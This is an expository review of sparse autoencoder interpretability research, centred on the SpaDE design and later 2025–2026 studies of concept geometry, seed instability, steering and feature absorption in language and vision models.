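Hindupur and colleagues tried a range of sparsity settings for the other three designs and reported the best F1 scores they found. For SpaDE, they reused the penalty strength that had worked on the artificial clusters, so careful tuning is unlikely to explain SpaDE's lead. They add that the other designs' settings did not transfer from one task to another. If that held more widely, it would be a practical advantage for SpaDE.

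The reason for the lead is less certain. Hindupur and colleagues infer from the lower scores of ReLU and JumpReLU that the parts of speech differ in how linearly separable they are, and they infer the same about image classes in the fourth experiment. But low scores do not prove this, since a separable concept can also fail to get its own latent, as in Google DeepMind's jailbreak test. Training a linear probe for each part of speech would have tested the inference directly.

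SpaDE also represented a part of speech differently depending on where in the sentence it occurred, while the other designs represented it more uniformly. This might reflect real structure in the transformer's activations or be another case of overspecialisation, and F1 scores for parts of speech are not enough to determine which.

### Image classes in DINOv2

DINOv2 is a vision model that learned from images without labels. The fourth experiment uses its base version and Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily recognised classes and about 1,500 images per class. DINOv2 represents each image as 261 tokens, most of which stand for patches of the image. The SAEs were trained on the full set of tokens 50 times, for a total of about 200 million training examples, of which fewer than 4 million were distinct.

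SpaDE had the most monosemantic latents for every class. It reached an F1 of 1 on tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), French horn and gas pump. In the other designs, latents for different classes were often active together, but in SpaDE only certain pairs were.

Yet all four designs gave dissimilar codes to images of different classes, and to different parts of speech in the third experiment. So on real activations, the full ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK codes also separated the concepts. SpaDE's advantage was that a person could find a concept by looking at one latent. That is valuable for anyone who reads latents one by one, but it supports a narrower claim than the paper's statement that SAEs "fail to recover concepts" when they ignore the geometry.

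The most serious weakness of this experiment is that its SAEs were small. They had 200 latents for activations with 768 dimensions, whereas researchers normally use many more latents than dimensions, which the paper's appendix describes as the more interesting case. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later extracted 32,000 concepts from DINOv2. An SAE with few latents can represent fewer distinctions, so the ranking of the four designs might change at a more usual size.

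Class labels are also a crude standard for patches, since a patch of grass behind a dog is labeled only with the dog's breed. Hindupur and colleagues partly make up for this by mapping what individual SpaDE latents respond to, including fins, hands, faces, church windows and dog snouts. The maps make it plausible that SpaDE learned more than the ten classes. However, they cover only SpaDE's latents, so they do not establish the claim in the abstract that SpaDE found "previously hidden concepts". Testing that claim would require checking whether the other SAEs lack these latents, such as the one for snouts.

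It is also unclear how far results from one vision model carry over to others. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng compared 60 SAEs on five vision models and found that most of the variation in the SAEs' scores came from the choice of vision model. They also note that the field had no standard protocol for comparing vision SAEs.

### Gaps in the evidence

In all four experiments, each input has exactly one label. This suits SpaDE, whose codes sum to one, but the experiments give little evidence about how it would handle the overlapping concepts of ordinary text. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that patterns of joint activity should differ where concepts overlap, but they maintain that their argument about encoders still holds.

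None of the experiments uses a large language model. The paper is meant to help explain disappointing results from language models trained on ordinary text, but its own language model has two layers and was trained on a toy grammar. Others have since done more work on SpaDE, and *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) includes it in a comparison of SAE designs.

Hindupur and colleagues also did not test BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that they cite. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs instead of the k largest for each input, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. This removes the restriction that the second experiment was about, so TopK's poor results on clusters of unequal dimension may not apply to BatchTopK.

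"Projecting Assumptions" did not test steering either, so it is unknown whether SpaDE's latents are better for controlling a model. A high F1 is not enough to assume so. In their work on formal languages, Menon and colleagues found that latents that correlate with a feature of the input do not always causally affect the model's computation. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, treated the link between interpretable latents and successful steering as an open question and trained 90 SAEs on three language models to investigate it.

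The paper also does not measure seed instability, though a footnote mentions the concern that SAEs may learn directions far from the data, which may contribute to it. SpaDE might reduce the instability, because its penalty pulls active prototypes towards the data. Testing this would require training several SpaDE SAEs from different seeds and matching their latents, as Paulo and Belrose did for ReLU and TopK.

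Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of how to build assumptions about data into an SAE's design, and do not claim that it is the best SAE for all cases. Besides its reliance on distance, they warn that too much sparsity can produce latents that capture special cases instead of general concepts. They also expect geometric properties beyond the two they studied to matter. In their plain-language account, they doubt that any single architecture is best for all contexts, unless it builds in enough of the properties that matter for the problem at hand.

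## Tests, extensions and rival explanations, mid-2025 to late 2026

In June 2025, *From Flat to Hierarchical* proposed another SAE built around an assumption about concepts, this one meant for concepts that form hierarchies, such as animal and dog. Three of SpaDE's four designers (Lubana, Fel and Ba) wrote the paper with Valérie Costa and Bahareh Tolooshams. The SAE's encoder uses matching pursuit, an older sparse-coding method that picks the atom closest in direction to the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on what is left. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so the encoder can produce codes that a single layer cannot.

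ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE all assume that codes have no negative entries. If a model represents two opposite properties by opposite directions, these designs need a separate latent for each. In October 2025, Zhu and colleagues dropped this assumption with AbsTopK, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute value, positive or negative, so one latent can represent both properties.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained AbsTopK and TopK SAEs from several seeds each. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. On Pythia-160M, overlap was 63% for AbsTopK and 40% for TopK, but on DINOv2 it was about 52% for both. AbsTopK's reconstruction error was slightly higher on both models, contrary to earlier results.

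### Overlapping concepts

Lubana also co-wrote *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025), which tests SpaDE on the overlapping concepts that the original experiments lacked. Aaron Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate about 380,000 English sentences, each with a value for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific. They could also make two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often to test whether SAEs would confuse them.

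They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each concept value, they picked the latent that correlated best with it and measured the correlation again on sentences in which the concepts were independent. SpaDE's average score held steady until the correlation between the two chosen concept values reached 0.5, and then fell. SpaDE did not have the highest scores, though. TopK did well, and sparse shift autoencoders, which train on the differences between pairs of activations, had the best or nearly best results. Linear probes beat all of these methods at correlations up to 0.9, mostly by a wide margin.

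The SAEs still encoded all four concepts, and a simple classifier using the whole code could identify them almost perfectly. Most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept took up several latents, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy.

This was not a good test of SpaDE's main advantage, though. Mueller and colleagues had checked that linear probes could detect each concept value accurately, so the concepts did not need curved boundaries. The SAEs also differed greatly in sparsity, which may partly explain any ranking of the designs. On Pythia-70M, 33% to 46% of the latents in the SpaDE and ReLU SAEs were active on a typical input, compared with 2.4% for TopK.

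The study also tested steering. It set the best latent for each concept to five times its maximum value and used probes on the model's last layer to see what changed. The intended concept usually became stronger, but unrelated ones changed too, so even latents that track a single concept can be poor tools for steering. The main steering scores cover ReLU, TopK and shift autoencoders but not SpaDE.

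### Curved concepts in a large language model

An April 2026 study involving Fel and Lubana, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), extended the argument to a large language model, Llama 3.1 8B. It examined concept manifolds, the curved, low-dimensional shapes along which a model represents the values of a concept. The researchers gave the model sets of similar sentences in which mainly one thing varied, such as a year, a temperature or a colour. The activations for years formed a helix, and those for weekdays formed a circle. When the researchers moved an activation along such a shape, the model's predictions changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

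They then trained 25 SAEs of five designs, including ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, on 500 million tokens of text. To compare receptive fields, they sampled points in a three-dimensional space around the weekday circle and coloured each point by its most active latent. The regions differed as predicted, with linear separation in ReLU SAEs and separation by angle in TopK SAEs. This result is reassuring, but the test was not a demanding one, because the shapes follow from the encoders' formulas. What the SAEs learned about each concept matters more.

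Ideally, a small, fixed group of atoms would span the subspace that contains the whole shape. The same latents would then be active for every value of the concept, and their activation levels would give the position along the curve. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. At the other extreme, which they call shattering, each latent covers its own short stretch of the curve. The Llama SAEs fell between these extremes. When the concept was the calendar year, some latents were active only on years with a particular final digit, while others carried information about the decade. Reconstructing a shape well took many more latents than the shape had dimensions.

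This fragmentation occurred in all five designs. The designs learned different latents, and SpaDE's atoms were especially unlike the others. But on inputs from a single manifold, the codes of different SAEs arranged the values in much the same way. These results support the claim that an SAE's design affects its latents, but count against the stronger claim that a design can miss a concept entirely. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately only if its code preserves their geometry.

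SpaDE, however, reconstructed them poorly, explaining about 62% of the variance, compared with roughly 85% for the standard designs. The researchers included it only for comparison, and tuning may account for part of the gap. The kind of text probably matters too, since SpaDE explained about 90% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B on Mueller and colleagues' simple sentences, compared with 78% for a much sparser TopK SAE.

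### Why sums of concepts may be hard for SpaDE

An activation from ordinary text usually combines several concepts. Bhalla and colleagues prove that when an SAE reconstructs such activations as weighted averages of its atoms, as SpaDE does, every atom can end up representing a combination of concepts instead of a single one. They assume that each activation is the sum of a point on one concept's manifold and a point on another's, and that the two manifolds lie in subspaces at right angles. If the atoms closely cover the data, none of them can lie near the first concept's own manifold, because each also contains a contribution from the second concept.

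For example, suppose a model gives each of the seven days of the week and twelve months its own unit vector, with all 19 at right angles to one another, and represents a date by adding a day vector and a month vector. An ordinary SAE can represent every combination with 19 latents, two of them active at a time, while an SAE whose atoms lie on the data needs 84, one for each combination.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows that SpaDE's encoder does not force it to learn the combinations. If there is a prototype and an atom at twice each day and month vector, any date has a squared distance of 2 from the prototypes for its own day and month and 6 from all the others. With β = 1, sparsemax gives the correct day and month a weight of ½ each, and the average of their atoms is exactly the date.

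But SpaDE's penalty for this code is ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2 on every input, whereas it would be zero with a prototype on each of the 84 combinations. So if SpaDE has enough latents, the penalty favours a prototype for each combination. This suits mutually exclusive clusters, as in the original experiments, better than sums of concepts. It could plausibly explain the low figure on Llama, though this is only an inference. Bhalla and colleagues suggest dividing the code into blocks that each sum to one, so that different concepts could use different blocks.

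### Reading latents in groups

If a concept is spread over many latents, people could try to read those latents together. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, a June 2026 paper by a team that included none of the original authors, works out when this can succeed. This depends on the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its points. A single ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if its hull does not overlap the hull of all the other points. A group of ReLU latents that must all be active can isolate it if no other points lie inside its hull. Such a group can therefore isolate a cluster in the middle of a ring, but not the ring itself.

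Like Hindupur and colleagues, the team measured F1 scores. For a surrounded cluster in artificial data, a ReLU SAE's score rose from 0.41 with one latent to 0.89 with seven. For images of tench, it rose from 0.45 with one latent to 0.77 with five. Yet a linear classifier could separate tench from the rest more easily than any other class, so a single ReLU latent can do badly even when a flat boundary would work well.

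For 12 of the 15 image and text concepts, the highest score in either design came from a single TopK latent. This fits the original argument that competition between latents allows more flexible receptive fields, and it shows that designs other than SpaDE can benefit from that competition.

To find groups without labels, Engels and colleagues had clustered atoms by cosine similarity, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this worked poorly on the three manifolds they tested. Grouping latents that tended to be active together or to exclude one another worked better. In Llama, this recovered the manifolds for temperature and colour and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method an unreliable workaround because many latents respond to more than one thing.

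### Does geometry explain the negative results?

Hindupur and colleagues had suggested that the encoders' assumptions might explain why SAEs trained from different seeds disagree. But Paulo and Belrose had found this disagreement between SAEs of the same design, which make the same assumptions, so the assumptions alone can't explain it. Bhalla and colleagues supply the missing step, which is that latents can cover a curved concept in many equally good ways, and the random start determines which one an SAE learns.

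The best evidence on this step comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. About half of the latents in an SAE had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% had a close match in at most 5%. These unstable latents had different atoms in each run, but the atoms occupied much the same subspace. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features shared a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 features in nearly every run, but latents for the shared plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

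So different seeds can divide the same region in different ways, as the explanation requires. But curvature may have little to do with this. The plane in the artificial data is flat, and the unstable atoms in GPT-2 spread over about 60% of the dimensions of activation space, while a circle of weekdays needs only two. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this mechanism may not account for every unstable latent.

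They also found almost the same share of unstable latents in TopK (9.8%) as in BatchTopK (9.7%), although only TopK imposes the same k on every input. TopK's trouble with concepts of different dimension is therefore unlikely to be a main cause of instability. The unstable latents may also matter less than one would expect from their number. Removing them did little harm to reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, and many responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments.

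Geometry explains less well why SAEs do worse than linear probes. If a linear probe detects a concept almost perfectly, as in Google DeepMind's jailbreak test, a half-space fits that concept closely, so a poor fit can't explain why a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE does worse. TopK SAEs could still have a problem, because two concepts in the same direction but at different distances from the origin are linearly but not angularly separable. The training data probably mattered in the jailbreak test, because further training on chat data narrowed the gap.

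Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with a single latent works poorly because it pushes an activation off the curved shape where activations normally lie. This can be at most part of the explanation, since difference in means also moves activations in a straight line, yet it steered better than SAE latents in AxBench. Mueller and colleagues also found that steering one concept affected others, even though linear probes could easily detect those concepts.

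### Rival explanations

Training choices can make SAEs unstable even when no concepts are curved. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, made artificial data by adding up a few randomly chosen directions for each input. When a TopK SAE had the correct k and as many latents as there were directions, its atoms matched the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. In larger experiments, the average similarity between two runs was 0.77 when the SAEs had twice as many latents as directions, and 0.60 when they had a tenth as many. With too many latents, several can match the same direction about equally well, and with too few, an SAE cannot represent all the directions.

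On Pythia-160M, the team tuned each design for agreement between runs and reached an average similarity of 0.80 with TopK. Paulo and Belrose's 42% counts only latents that pass a threshold, so it conflicts less with this average than it seems to. The rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51, and the most common had 0.96.

Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU, but two other groups (Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues) found the reverse. Many latents in Song's ReLU SAEs were rarely active, which lowered their average consistency. Anyone comparing the stability of SAE designs therefore needs to specify how stability was measured and how the SAEs were tuned.

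Another possible explanation is the wrong level of sparsity. Song and colleagues found that runs agreed less when SAEs were too sparse or not sparse enough. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, raising k from 32 to 80 improved reconstruction but increased the share of unstable latents from 5.3% to 11.8%. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) and found a different problem. The latents that accounted for the largest share of total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the others, and sparser SAEs concentrated more of their activation in a few latents. An SAE can therefore have a good average interpretability score even though its most important latents are hard to interpret.

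Sparsity can also cause feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption* (2024). For example, a latent that seems to stand for words beginning with s may stay inactive on some of those words because a more specific latent activates instead. The code then needs one fewer active latent, but the general latent has exceptions that are hard to predict. Absorption could therefore make a latent a poor detector even of a linearly separable concept, a failure that the half-space argument cannot explain.

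*A Geometric View* complicates this account. In one TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the general latent for tokens beginning with s missed 682 of them, and on 306 of those a latent for the fragment "st" was active instead. The "st" latent also responded to "estanding", which doesn't begin with s, so it was not simply a special case of the general latent. The study also found that in TopK SAEs the general latent usually had a positive value on the tokens it missed, but was left inactive because k other latents had larger values. In these SAEs the encoder's design contributes to absorption, so the two explanations overlap.

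Nelson and colleagues treated instability as a question of identifiability, asking when the data determine a unique code. Locatello, a co-author, had earlier proved the impossibility result for disentanglement. The group proved that for some sets of atoms, any sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well with different latents active. Even two SAEs with identical atoms could therefore detect different concepts in the same input.

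They also prove that two SAEs must nearly agree, in both atoms and codes, if reconstruction error is low, the atoms active on any two inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, and the data contains enough different combinations of concepts. These conditions concern the atoms and the data, and an SAE could violate them even if its encoder suited the shape of every concept.

Nelson's team also tried to improve the encoder by letting it revise its code in five steps. On artificial data, two runs with this encoder then had almost identical sets of active latents. On Pythia-160M, the team combined the encoder with AbsTopK and a penalty on overlapping atoms. This version had the lowest reconstruction error of the four tested, but the overlap between runs was only 38%, slightly below that of an ordinary TopK SAE. They conclude that the main remaining obstacle is probably optimisation rather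 than the encoder's limited flexibility.
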